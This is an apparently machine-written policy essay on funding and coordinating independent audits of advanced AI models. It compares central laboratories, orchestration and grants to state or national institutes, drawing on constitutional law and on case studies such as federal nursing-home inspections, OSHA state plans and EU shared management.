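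"CERN for AI" had come to mean many things by 2025, when RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* distinguished five concepts and proposed a way to compare their value. Under the most ambitious proposals, the central laboratory would build advanced AI as well as study it. TIME's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* describes one such laboratory, called MAGIC, an international facility with the exclusive right to do high-risk AI research. Independent work of that kind would be illegal.

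Scholefield and colleagues review several plans for a central laboratory. In one, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models with more than 10²³ computing operations. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 200 times as many. The plan would therefore move most of the leading companies' work to one institution. Belfield himself proposes a US-led partnership of companies and governments, because he expects the largest training runs to become too expensive for almost any single company.

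These plans are mainly about who should be allowed to build dangerous systems. One careful developer may be safer than several in a race, but having only one makes outside examiners more necessary. If the only laboratory with advanced models also tests them, nobody else can check whether it is too lenient with itself. Scholefield and colleagues instead propose a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project to build advanced AI, but suggests that the project's government could work with other countries on ways to verify agreements. It cites as a precedent the worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions.

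### Coordination without grants

A central body could also spend almost nothing on tests and instead persuade others to work together. Political scientists call this orchestration. The orchestrator cannot command the other bodies, so it steers them by bringing them together, giving them information and endorsing good practice. Some orchestrators also offer material help, but the cheapest version involves no grants.

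Using an orchestrator to coordinate countries' work works well when they are already willing to pay. Suppose two countries each want a £5 million set of biology tests and a £5 million set of cybersecurity tests, and each set is worth £6 million to each country. Without coordination, both countries build both sets, for £20 million in total. If the orchestrator persuades each country to build a different set and share it, they get both kinds of tests for £10 million, but they can't compare two independently designed sets of each kind.

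Orchestration does not help when a test suite costs £10 million but is worth only £6 million to the country that could build it. A conference may convince that country's officials that the tests are important, but it does not cover the £4 million difference.

The international network of AI safety institutes already does some of this work when its members run joint tests and compare their logs. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, wanted charitable foundations to go further and set up a body that would bring governments together, develop best practices and share what it learned. They chose foundations because governments might take years to agree on a permanent institution. They estimate that American private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance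 and policy. That much money would cover much of the cost of a body that only had to pay its own staff and organise meetings.

An orchestrator's weakness is that anyone can ignore it. In October 2026, around 400 scientists called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Such a body could do both without a laboratory or a grants budget. But the scientists also argued that the industry's voluntary commitments were not enough, and companies have little reason to report embarrassing accidents unless they have to.

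### When each option is stronger

One laboratory is the better choice when dividing the work would ruin it. This can happen when there are too few experts for more than one good team, or when the research needs the weights of a model so dangerous that every extra copy is a serious risk. The laboratory's members must also trust each other with its secrets, and developers must agree to give it access to their newest models, or its researchers will only be able to study older ones.

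Most evaluations do not meet these conditions. Institutes can often test a model on its developer's computers, and several countries already have institutes that can do this. Researchers still disagree about methods, so a fund can gain a lot by paying for different ones. It loses this advantage if it dictates every test, because the institutes then share the same blind spots, as a central laboratory would, and the fund still bears the extra cost of supporting several of them. Grantees also need to be competent, and in a country with no qualified examiners the fund may have to pay for training first.

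Coordination alone is enough when the main problem is duplication or incompatible rules and when each country would pay for its share of the work anyway. It is also the easiest option to start with while governments are still arguing about a budget.

A central body could combine these options by running one secure computing centre for the most sensitive models and paying several institutes to test them there with their own methods. The institutes would share the high cost of security and machines but reach their own conclusions. The centre's operator would have to give all the institutes equal access, including any whose last report displeased the developer.

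## When may a central government pay for work that it cannot command?

Many of the bodies that could test or audit AI models belong to governments with constitutional rights, such as American states, German Länder and the member countries of the European Union. A central government may have money to offer them but no authority to give them orders. For example, the US federal government could probably offer Illinois $20 million a year to audit AI developers, but Illinois could ignore an order to do the same audits. The constitution determines whether the central government may make such an offer and how hard it may press the other government to accept.

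### Orders that Congress cannot give

In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled on a law that pushed each state to arrange the disposal of its own low-level radioactive waste. Congress offered money to states that met its deadlines and let disposal sites charge more for waste from the other states and eventually refuse it. A state that still had no solution had to take ownership of the waste or regulate it as Congress directed. The Court upheld the payments and the disposal-site rules but struck down the final requirement, because it made states choose between two things that Congress had no power to order.

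*Printz v. United States* (1997) concerned a much smaller demand. Congress had told local sheriffs and police chiefs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a national computer system was ready. Two sheriffs sued and won by five votes to four, even though the job was temporary and mostly clerical. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court applied the same rule to a federal law that stopped states from legalising sports betting, so Congress also cannot order a state legislature not to legislate on a subject.

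Congress cannot order state officials to carry out a federal program, a rule lawyers call the ban on commandeering. The ban protects states but not companies, so Congress could require AI developers to admit federal auditors, and that law would override any conflicting state law. But if Congress wanted Illinois officials to do the auditing, it would have to persuade the state, usually by offering money.

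### How much pressure may a grant contain?

The U.S. Constitution lets Congress spend money for the "general welfare", and Congress can attach conditions that it could not impose as orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* describes four main limits on the conditions Congress can set for states. A condition must be clear enough for the state to know what it is accepting, and it must relate to the purpose of the money. It must not coerce the state or break another constitutional rule.

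In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court applied these limits loosely. South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy weak beer. Congress wanted a drinking age of 21 everywhere, so it withheld 5% of federal highway money from states with a lower one. The Court upheld the condition, accepting that highway money and the drinking age were related because both concerned safe travel between states.

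Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed. In the National Constitution Center's extract from *South Dakota v. Dole*, she accepts that Congress, when it pays for a highway, may "insist that the highway be a safe one", but she thought a state's general rules on selling alcohol were too distant from building roads. Her view would have made the test much stricter. An essay from the Center points out that, under the existing test, one can usually describe a grant's purpose broadly enough to make almost any condition seem related.

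The limit on coercion also looked weak until 2012. Baker (2013) notes that *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012) (*NFIB*) was the first case in which the Court struck down an offer of federal money to the states as coercive. The case concerned Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The health-care law of 2010 required states to cover adults with incomes up to 133% of the federal poverty level. A state that refused could lose all its Medicaid money, including the money for people it already covered.

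KFF Health News' *Roberts Says Law's Offer To States On Medicaid* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts calling this "a gun to the head". Medicaid made up more than 20% of the average state's budget, and the federal government paid between 50% and 83% of the cost. A state that refused therefore risked losing at least a tenth of its budget, while South Dakota had risked less than half of one percent in *Dole*.

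The Court let the expansion stand. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* explains that the Court removed only the threat to withdraw all Medicaid funds, which in effect made the expansion voluntary. Congress could still offer new money for new patients, and some states, including Texas and Florida, turned it down.

Nobody knows where, between half a percent and ten percent of a state's budget, financial pressure becomes coercion. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *South Dakota v. Dole* notes that the Court named no threshold in 1987. The Court also declined to draw a line in 2012, and that one case, which involved an extreme sum, gives little guidance on smaller ones.

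### A federal grant for state AI audits

Suppose Congress offers each state $20 million a year to audit the developers of the most advanced AI models. In return, the state must use a federal test protocol for part of each audit, hand over its records and let federal staff repeat a sample of the tests. Illinois would be an obvious applicant because it was the first state to require independent third-party safety audits of such models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

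Congress would have to write conditions that are clear and related to the grant. If a state had to maintain "adequate safeguards against industry influence", it could reasonably claim later that it had not known what this meant. "No auditor may own shares in a company it audits" is much clearer. The requirement to share records would easily count as related to the grant, since the federal government needs the records to find out what it has paid for. A demand that the state also abolish its taxes on data centres would be harder to defend.

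Congress also could not pay a state to violate someone's constitutional rights. Suppose a funding condition required state inspectors to search an AI developer's files on demand and fine it on the spot if it objected. The Supreme Court ruled in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that hotels must have a chance to get a neutral review before being penalized for refusing to show their guest registers. The developer would probably make the same argument, and the state could not defend the search by saying that Congress had paid for it.

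A $20 million grant would not coerce a state. It is 0.04% of a $50 billion state budget, and a state that turned it down would be no worse off. The legal risk would arise if Congress instead threatened to take Medicaid money from every state without an AI audit office.

The tests leave Congress free to use the same power to discourage audits, so if it may pay Illinois to audit AI developers, it may also be able to pay the state to stop auditing them.

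### The broadband condition

President Trump tried something close to this in December 2025, though by executive order rather than a new law from Congress. The order (Federal Register, 2025) concerns the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet access. Trump told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws were to lose their share of the money left over after construction, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

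That leftover money is about half the programme. Officials and lawmakers had expected states to spend it on things like training workers and connecting patients to doctors online. The order also directed federal agencies to review their other discretionary grants and consider whether they could require states with conflicting AI laws to promise not to enforce those laws while a grant lasted.

The broadband part of the order cites two subsections of the 2021 law, 47 U.S.C. 1702(e) and (f), as its legal basis. These cover how states apply for the money and what they may spend it on. They give the federal broadband agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), some discretion over permitted uses, but they do not mention state AI laws. This legal basis is probably the order's weakest point. Congress can let an agency add conditions to a grant, but discretion over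 what a state buys with the money does not obviously allow the agency to exclude a state because of its other laws.

Democrats in the House of Representatives objected on similar grounds. In a letter quoted by Broadband Breakfast (*Roth*, 2026), they called the plan "blatantly unlawful" and an impoundment, meaning a president's refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated. They also warned that the plan could tie up the programme in years of lawsuits.

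The *Dole* tests raise further doubts. States had planned for their shares of the money before the condition existed, so they can argue that they had no clear notice of it. On relatedness, the order claims that a patchwork of AI laws threatens both the new networks and the AI applications that would run on them. A court that accepted a link between highway funds and the drinking age might accept this one too, but it is hard to see how a law on who pays for harm caused by a chatbot makes it more difficult to lay cable.

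Coercion is harder to judge. Missouri could lose about $900 million, or about 1.8% of its annual budget of roughly $50 billion. That share is several times what South Dakota risked in *Dole* and far below what states risked in *NFIB*. Missouri would also lose the money only once, whereas Medicaid money arrives every year.

The administration has been slow to carry out the threat. NTIA missed its 11 March 2026 deadline for naming the states that would lose money. By about June, the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws had stalled, according to Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time*. That month, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) found no indication that the White House had withheld money or sued a state over its AI law. In September, NTIA released some of the leftover funds for more construction. Broadband Breakfast's *Some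 Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reports that NTIA put off guidance on other uses, which would still have to name the excluded states. Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, reports that senators from both parties were still asking for the guidance on 30 September.

### A threat without a rule

Some legislators changed their plans anyway. A Missouri senator had proposed a bill that would always hold a person or company liable for harm caused by an AI model. In April 2026, colleagues told him they feared the bill would cost the state its $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Representatives in Louisiana withdrew or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them that the White House opposed them. The Louisiana case is weaker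 evidence about money, because Republican politicians may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with a Republican president regardless of the funding.

The national figures are also ambiguous. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, slightly fewer than the 121 passed by the same date in 2025. But the number of states that had passed one fell from 39 to 29. If the ten remaining states with legislatures still in session all passed an AI law, the total for the year would reach 39 states, compared with 46 in 2025.

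The threat of losing broadband money seems to have affected particular bills, but its effect is hard to find in the totals. If the threat had made states cautious, those with the most to lose should have been the least likely to pass new AI laws. States without a new AI law did have more broadband funding on average ($921 million) than states with one ($742 million), but that difference depends on California, which Brennen expected to pass an AI law later in the year. If California is counted among the states with new laws, those states have the higher average, $874 million compared with $780 million.

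California faced a different condition on its broadband money, which NTIA had actually written into the grant terms. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) describes "Condition 50", which would stop a state from enforcing its broadband laws, including any it passed later, against internet providers that receive programme money. The condition would last 14 years. California stood to receive $1.42 billion to connect 270,000 homes and businesses.

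*California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the state accepted the money in early November 2026 but disputed the terms. California still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law, which makes providers treat all internet traffic alike, and its "carrier of last resort" rules, which require some companies to offer service to anyone in their area. Two days later, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the federal agency had not changed its position. The two sides read the grant's terms differently, and a court may have to decide which is right.

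Condition 50 is much more closely related to broadband than a rule about AI laws is, and California knew about the condition before it accepted, so the condition would be harder to challenge as unrelated or unclear. A future grant for AI audits could contain a similar clause. A state might accept three years of funding for its auditors and find that it had given up its right to pass stricter AI laws for the next 14 years.

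### Germany restricts the money

German law is almost the reverse of American law, because the federal government can often make the 16 states (Länder) do its work. Article 83 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires the states to carry out federal laws unless the Basic Law provides otherwise. If parliament passed a law on AI audits, it could leave the inspections to state authorities, and the states would have to pay their own administrative costs under Article 104a.

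Germany's federal government needs constitutional permission to pay for work that belongs to the Länder (states). Article 104a of the Basic Law sets the general rule that each level of government pays for its own tasks, and Articles 91b and 104b make exceptions.

Article 91b of Germany's Basic Law covers joint funding of research by the federal government and the Länder (states). A constitutional reform in 2006 narrowed what the federal government could do at universities, which are the responsibility of the Länder. It could still join the Länder in permanently funding research institutes outside universities, including those of the Max Planck Society. At a university, it could support research projects and buildings, but not the running costs of a permanent institute. So if a university and a Max Planck institute had both wanted to set up an AI testing group, only the Max Planck institute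 could have expected permanent federal money.

Parliament loosened this rule with an amendment that took effect in 2015. The federal government and the Länder may now agree to jointly fund science, research and teaching in cases of more than regional importance, including permanent funding for university institutes. All 16 Länder must consent to any agreement that mainly concerns universities, unless it is for research buildings and large equipment. A single Land can therefore block joint funding for university laboratories in the other 15.

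Article 104b covers federal aid for major investments by Länder and municipalities. The 2006 version allowed this aid only in fields where the federal government could also make laws, which excluded most of education. When the federal government wanted to renovate schools in 2009 to stimulate the economy during the financial crisis, it had to present much of the work as energy saving. Parliament then added an exception for natural disasters and other emergencies.

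A new Article 104c went further. From 2017, it allowed the federal government to help poorer municipalities invest in schools, and a 2019 amendment extended this to all municipalities. The amendment made possible a €5 billion programme to equip schools with digital technology. Money under Article 104b must still be temporary and decline over time, and since 2019 the constitution has also required additionality, meaning that the money must come on top of what the Länder spend themselves.

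A Land that wanted federal help for an AI audit office might get money for servers under Article 104b, because servers are an investment. It could not use that article to pay its auditors' salaries for twenty years. A university institute that researched new tests would have a better chance of federal funding under Article 91b.

### Canada and Australia

Canada's constitution makes hospitals and education mainly provincial responsibilities and doesn't expressly let the federal government spend money in those fields. Federal governments have inferred such a power from their right to raise taxes and dispose of public property. Under the Canada Health Act of 1984, a province receives its full federal health payment only if its insurance plan meets five criteria, including universal coverage. The federal government can't order a province to run such a plan, but it can reduce the payment. Quebec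 in particular has long objected that this lets the federal government set policy in areas that belong to the provinces.

Section 96 of Australia's constitution lets parliament grant money to any state "on such terms and conditions as the Parliament thinks fit". The High Court has read this broadly. In 1942 it upheld a scheme that gave money to states if they stopped collecting their own income tax.

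The Australian government has less freedom when it wants to bypass the states. In two cases brought by Ron Williams, the High Court ruled in 2012 and 2014 that the government had no power to fund school chaplains by contracting directly with the organisations that supplied them. The government then gave the money to the states under section 96, and the programme continued. An Australian fund for AI audits might likewise have to send its money through a state treasury unless parliament could connect the fund to one of its own powers, such as its power over corporations.

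### The European Union

The European Union has only the powers that its member countries have given it in treaties. In most fields that the Union shares with its members, a national government may legislate only to the extent that the Union has not. In research, however, Article 4(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Union run programmes, but its use of this power must not prevent member countries from using theirs.

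If the European Union paid five universities to develop tests for dangerous biological knowledge in AI models, France could still legally pay a sixth to develop different ones. It would not need the Union's permission or have to show that its tests were better. This legal freedom to duplicate work is useful when nobody knows which test is right. It doesn't guarantee that France will find the money, and a French ministry may well cut its own programme because the Union already has one.

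The Union can also sign grant agreements directly with universities, companies and institutes, as it does in its Horizon Europe research programme. Unlike Australia with its chaplains, it doesn't need to send the money through another government.

Audits of companies fall under a different power, the Union's power to regulate its internal market. The AI Act, which rests on this power, requires each member country to designate authorities to enforce it and to give them adequate staff and money. The US Congress could not impose such a duty on Illinois. The Union can therefore require member countries to carry out inspections at their own expense, whereas it can fund their research without commanding it.

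### An international organisation has only its contracts

An ordinary international organisation has less power than any of these central governments. It cannot tax citizens, and its decisions do not normally override national law. Member countries owe it what they promised in its founding treaty, but most can leave. The United Nations can take away a member's vote in the General Assembly once that member owes two years' worth of contributions, but it cannot collect the debt.

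A central government can still offer a contract to an institution it cannot command. Suppose an international AI fund offers Kenya's national institute $2 million to test a model and publish the results. The contract would bind the institute and the fund but not Kenya's government, which could forbid the institute to sign, or let it sign and then cut its normal budget by $2 million.

A separate agreement with Kenya's government would help, because the government could promise to keep paying the institute and to let it publish. But the fund would have no equivalent of the US Supreme Court or the EU's Court of Justice to enforce that promise unless Kenya also agreed to be bound by a court or an arbitrator. In practice, the fund's main remedy is to stop paying, which hurts the institute it wanted to support.

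### Who does each rule protect?

The ban on commandeering protects Illinois from Congress, but it does not protect an Illinois audit office from a governor who wants it to drop a finding. Similarly, Article 4(3) leaves France free to run its own research programme or to close it. Both rules protect a government's right to decide, which the government can use against its own institute.

The limit on coercion has a similar gap. A court compares the money at stake with the state's budget, so losing a $20 million audit grant looks trivial at 0.04%, even if the grant pays all of the audit office's salaries. The office's director knows she could lose that money when she decides how strongly to word a report that the federal government may dislike.

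Other rules protect the people who do the work. Article 5(3) of Germany's Basic Law guarantees freedom of research, and university scientists can invoke it against federal and Land governments. A testing office that takes instructions from a minister has a much weaker claim to this protection. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially.

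The First Amendment's free-speech guarantee gives private grantees in the United States some protection. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required private groups to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive federal money for HIV work. The government could decide what to fund, but it could not use the grant to control what the groups said outside the funded project. An American testing firm could probably rely on this ruling if a grant required it to support the government's general policy on AI. It would have a weaker case for publishing funded test results against the grant's terms, because the Court gives the government much more control inside the project it pays for. In 2020, the Court ruled that foreign organisations working abroad do not have this protection, so an institute in Nairobi with an American grant would need a contract that protects its freedom to speak.

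## What happens when a central government pays states to inspect?

Illinois could turn down a federal grant to audit AI developers, but like every other state, it already inspects nursing homes with federal money. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, relies on state inspectors to check about 15,000 homes with roughly 1.2 million residents. A home must meet federal rules to receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, or from Medicaid. CMS also repeats some of the states' inspections, which provides unusually good evidence of how well the states inspect.

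### Federal rules, state inspectors

CMS writes the standards. In 2008 there were about 200, on subjects such as residents' rights and quality of care, according to *Nursing Homes* (2008) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. A state agency must inspect each home at least every 15 months and investigate complaints. The inspectors examine the care of a sample of residents and grade each fault from A to L by how many residents it affects and how badly. GAO calls a fault serious if it is graded G to L, which means that it harmed residents or put them in immediate danger.

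The federal government pays all reasonable costs of inspecting for Medicare and 75% of the costs of inspecting for Medicaid, according to *CMS Could Improve Oversight of States’ Use of Contract Surveyors* (2026), an audit by the health department's inspector general. If an inspection costs $20,000 and half of that falls under each programme, the state pays $2,500.

### Inspecting the same home twice

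Federal law requires CMS to check at least 5% of the homes that each state inspects in a year. Federal inspectors can either watch a state team at work or do a back-check, in which they repeat the inspection themselves. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, CMS watched 4,023 inspections and repeated 976. But state inspectors probably take more care when a federal official is watching, so the repeat inspections are better evidence of what they normally do.

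The federal team arrives 10 to 30 working days after the state team. It should have the same number of people and look at at least half of the same residents. If it finds a problem that the state team did not report, it has to decide whether the problem existed during the state team's visit and whether the state team had enough evidence to report it. A problem with a resident who moved in after that visit does not count against the state.

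GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2010) covers 1,139 repeat inspections from fiscal years 2002 to 2008. In 161 of them, or about 14%, the state team had missed at least one serious deficiency. The yearly rate ranged from 11.1% to 17.5%, with no clear trend. In about 70% of the repeat inspections, the state had missed a less serious problem. The 2008 report found that inspectors most often missed poor care, such as failures to feed residents properly or prevent pressure sores.

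Most homes have no serious deficiency to miss, so the miss rate among homes that do have one is higher than 14%. In 2007, state inspectors reported a serious deficiency in about a fifth of homes. Out of 100 homes, that would mean 20 with a reported serious deficiency and 14 with a missed one. If no home is in both groups, 34 homes have serious problems, and inspectors missed something serious in 14 of them, or 41%. If the groups overlap, the share is higher. This is a rough calculation, because CMS did not choose the homes at random and GAO warns against projecting the results to all inspections.

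The figures for individual states are even less certain. In 5 of 14 repeat inspections in South Dakota, federal teams found a serious deficiency that the state had missed, the highest rate in the country. But if fifty states had the same 14% rate and 14 repeat inspections each, about two of them would show five or more misses by chance. A bad agency can also look good by chance. CMS repeated 163 inspections in fiscal 2008, or about three per state. If an agency misses something serious in 30% of its inspections, three repeat inspections will find no misses about a third of the time.

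GAO had some other evidence that the differences were real. In six of the nine states with the highest rates in its 2008 report, the federal officials who watched inspections also gave below-average marks for investigating problems and drawing conclusions from the evidence. CMS made poor use of such comparisons. It had not noticed that many repeat inspections were missing from its database, and it told GAO it did not plan to ask its regional offices why the two kinds of check sometimes disagreed.

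CMS also uses the checks for training. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, says that for fiscal 2026 CMS offices are to choose homes with the state agency and favour those that offer good training opportunities. This may help inspectors learn, but it makes the results a worse measure of their work, because the agency under review helps choose the homes.

A newer problem is that a private inspection firm could end up checking its own work. States short of staff increasingly hire private inspectors. Maryland's budget for 2027, for instance, includes $3.9 million for contract nurses to investigate overdue complaints, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Analysis of the FY 2027 Maryland Executive Budget* (2026). HHS OIG found that CMS hires some of the same contractors for its repeat inspections. CMS did not track which states used contractors and said that overseeing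 them was not its job. It has since agreed to record whether each inspector is an employee or a contractor.

### A budget that stood still

Congress decides each year how much CMS can spend on Medicare inspections. The inspection budget stayed at about $397 million from fiscal 2014 to 2022, while consumer prices rose by nearly a quarter.

State agencies carried out 69,779 complaint inspections in fiscal 2019 and 91,456 in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS budget proposal would shift nursing facility oversight*. Over the same period, routine inspections fell from 27,658 to 20,356, and CMS projected 18,901 for 2026. CMS had told the agencies to put complaints first, which is reasonable when an agency can't do both, since a complaint may concern someone who is in danger now. But routine inspections are partly for residents who may not be able to complain, such as those with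 dementia.

Many of the state agencies that inspect nursing homes could not fill their posts. In May 2023 the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Casey Unveils New Report Detailing Nursing Home Oversight Crisis* reported that 32 state agencies had vacancy rates of at least 20%, and that one home in nine had gone two years without a full inspection. The committee's chairman, Casey (2023), told a hearing that at least half of the inspector posts were empty in nine agencies. Kentucky had the highest vacancy rate, 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nursing home inspection staff troubles increasing*.

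States blamed the frozen federal budget, but they also set their inspectors' pay. Many inspectors are nurses, who can often earn more elsewhere. In Colorado, 15 of 47 inspector posts were vacant, and the state agency was waiting for the legislature to approve a 3% raise, according to HHS OIG's *CMS Should Take Further Action To Address States With Poor Performance* (2022). CMS considered such state policies outside its control, although it paid for new posts in one state. A central body can cover almost the whole cost of an inspection and still not get the inspection, because someone else sets the inspectors' pay.

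In fiscal 2024, states completed 72% to 75% of the inspections due at nursing homes. For 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) expected only 65% to be completed for most types of nursing home, even though it was asking Congress for $442 million, up from $412 million in 2024. Its request for 2027 is $487 million, which LeadingAge reports is meant to pay for only 78% of the mandatory inspections.

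CMS has also made some inspections shorter. Since September 2026, a new procedure has allowed state teams to inspect highly rated homes in roughly half the time, with fewer inspectors and a smaller sample of residents, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in long-term care. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Announces Risk-Based Surveys Expanding Nationwide* reports that about 12% of homes qualify. If those homes used to take as long to inspect as the others, the change saves about 6% of the time states spend on routine inspections.

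The advocacy site NursingHome411 objects that inspectors often fail to identify harm, which inflates the ratings. The repeat inspections support this worry. A home can have a good rating because the last team missed a problem, and the new procedure then makes the next team less likely to find it.

### Penalties that CMS gave back

CMS scores each state agency every year. In a 2022 report, HHS OIG found that 28 of the 52 agencies (including Puerto Rico's and Washington, D.C.'s) had failed the same measure for at least three years in a row between fiscal 2015 and 2018. CMS replied that some measures are so strict that a single late inspection can be enough to fail. That strictness does not explain the results in Massachusetts, which started investigating between 17% and 36% of urgent complaints within ten days, against a target of 95%.

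An agency that fails a measure has to write a plan to correct the problem. Delaware investigated 79% of urgent complaints on time in 2016 and only 36% in 2017. It then resubmitted its previous plan word for word, and the figure fell to 31%. Rhode Island's plan for each of three failed measures was to "work to achieve 100 percent".

If plans and training do not help, CMS can approach the governor, reduce the state's funding or end the agreement. It can also deduct 75% of the estimated cost of inspections that a state failed to do on time. Over the four years that HHS OIG studied, CMS deducted $5.1 million, less than 0.5% of what it allotted to the states, and gave back $3 million in one-off payments.

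CMS had a good reason to be lenient. The deduction comes out of the money for future inspections, so an agency that is behind because it has too few inspectors may fall further behind. According to The Regulatory Review's *State Failures to Survey Nursing Homes* (2022), CMS hesitated to use sanctions more often because they might worsen the staff shortages.

A more promising method was to hold some money back and release it when the state caught up. CMS withheld $668,000 from one state until it met several targets, and the number of nursing homes with overdue inspections fell from 113 to 1 in a year. A state can still earn withheld money by doing the work, whereas a deduction punishes it for a year that is already over. CMS used the method in 15 states, and one regional official called it highly effective. But CMS did not systematically compare it with other remedies, and the state with 113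 overdue inspections may be an unusually good example.

CMS also wrote to senior officials in three states, and in Georgia and Kansas it raised the possibility of ending the agreement. Both states improved in some respects. CMS has never ended such an agreement. Its staff told HHS OIG that doing so would be "unpractical", because whoever took over would have to hire and train inspectors, and for a while nobody would inspect the homes.

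This problem dates back to at least 1999, when GAO's *Nursing Home Care* found that CMS, then under another name, had too few effective sanctions against state agencies with serious problems.

### Taking back workplace safety

The federal government has more experience replacing states in workplace safety, at least formally. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces in much of the country, but a state can take over if its programme is "at least as effective" as the federal one. In 2023, 21 states and Puerto Rico had done so for private employers, according to Barab (2023), a former OSHA official. The federal government pays up to half the cost of these programmes. Unlike nursing-home agencies, these states can write their own standards, which may be stricter than OSHA's.

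That freedom makes the states harder to compare, and for a long time OSHA did not say what "effective" meant in practice. In the 1980s, GAO's *Improvements Needed in Monitoring State Plans for Occupational Safety and Health* found that OSHA had not defined acceptable levels of performance. A later GAO review, *Occupational Safety and Health*, found that OSHA still lacked the information to judge the programmes properly.

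OSHA's routine monitoring of Nevada apparently revealed little about how well the state investigated deaths at work. OSHA's reports were favourable at a time when journalists were sharply criticising the state's handling of 25 deaths. After complaints and questions from Congress, OSHA carried out a special review in 2009 and found significant problems, according to the labour department's inspector general (DOL OIG, 2011). OSHA then began to review case files on site in other states too.

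Nevada's programme was also short of money. Its governor froze hiring in 2010, and the legislature cut wages the next year. The state carried out 1,254 inspections, 59% of its goal, and some applicants turned down interviews after learning that the starting salary was $35,997. These details come from a GAO report that Occupational Health & Safety's *State Plans Falling Short of Inspection Goals; GAO* (2013) summarises. Some states returned federal money because they could not fund their own half. When OSHA pays half of a programme's budget, a state that cuts its contribution by $1 million can lose another $1 million from OSHA.

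If a state does badly enough, OSHA can withdraw its approval. In 2023 a union petitioned it to do this in South Carolina, relying largely on data that OSHA compiles. But if OSHA took over the work of a programme that costs $10 million a year, its spending would rise from $5 million to $10 million, and the state would save $5 million. OSHA would also need inspectors. It could hire the state's, but a failing programme often has too few.

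OSHA's approval process makes this worse. For a period after it first approves a state's programme, OSHA can keep enforcing the law alongside the state (OSHA, 2015). When it grants final approval, it gives up its authority over the matters the state covers. It then has little reason to keep local inspectors who know the area's factories and building sites.

The threat still has some force, because a governor may care about keeping control or may prefer state inspectors to federal ones. But its force depends on the state wanting the programme, and a state tired of paying for it might be happy to lose it.

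### European money that member states spend and check

The European Union also relies on its members to check work it pays for, but these checks concern how the money is used. Under an arrangement called shared management, national authorities pay out much of the EU budget and are the first to check recipients' spending. This money includes cohesion funding, which goes largely to poorer regions.

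Suppose a Polish town wants a grant for a water treatment plant. A managing authority, usually a ministry or a regional government, chooses the project and checks the town's invoices. A separate national audit authority re-examines a sample of projects and estimates how much of the spending broke the rules. The European Commission reviews the audit authority's work, can repeat some of its checks, and can take money back from the member state, which it calls a financial correction. The European Court of Auditors, which is independent of the Commission, draws its own sample of payments from the whole EU budget and traces them to the recipients.

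Each body can use the work of the one before it, which is cheaper than starting again. But if the audit authority overlooks a faulty contract, the Commission may accept its report and miss it too, so the Court's own sample is an important safeguard.

In *Errors in EU spending persist while debt burden increases*, the European Court of Auditors estimated the level of error in EU spending at 3.6% for 2024, lower than the year before but higher than the 3% it found for 2021. The Court gave an adverse opinion on EU expenditure for the sixth year in a row, according to The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge procedure*. An adverse opinion means that the Court found the errors too large and widespread to call the spending as a whole legal and regular.

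An error is a payment, or part of one, that the EU should not have made because someone broke the rules. For example, the town may have built an excellent plant but chosen the builder without a proper tender. EU Reporter's *Billions of euro of EU funds misspent in error, fraud cases up* calls the money "misappropriated", which suggests theft, but it also reports the auditors' finding that most errors came from difficulties in applying complicated rules. A useless plant with perfect paperwork does not count as an error, so if an AI fund copied this measure, an institute could get a perfect score for bad tests as long as it followed the spending rules.

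The Commission has long objected that a yearly estimate makes its programmes look worse than they are. The programmes run for several years, and the Commission and the member states can recover money after the Court has drawn its sample. The Commission therefore publishes its own, usually lower, estimate of the error that will remain after these corrections. It also disputes how the Court counts some breaches, especially in public tenders where the EU got what it paid for.

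The first objection is fair as long as somebody makes the corrections. In November 2025 the European Court of Auditors reported that the Commission had decided only once in ten years to impose a financial correction on cohesion money from the 2014–2020 budget period. Member states had made corrections themselves, possibly because they feared that the Commission would otherwise impose larger ones. In the Court's view, this deterrent effect could not be demonstrated.

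### Testing a model instead of a nursing home

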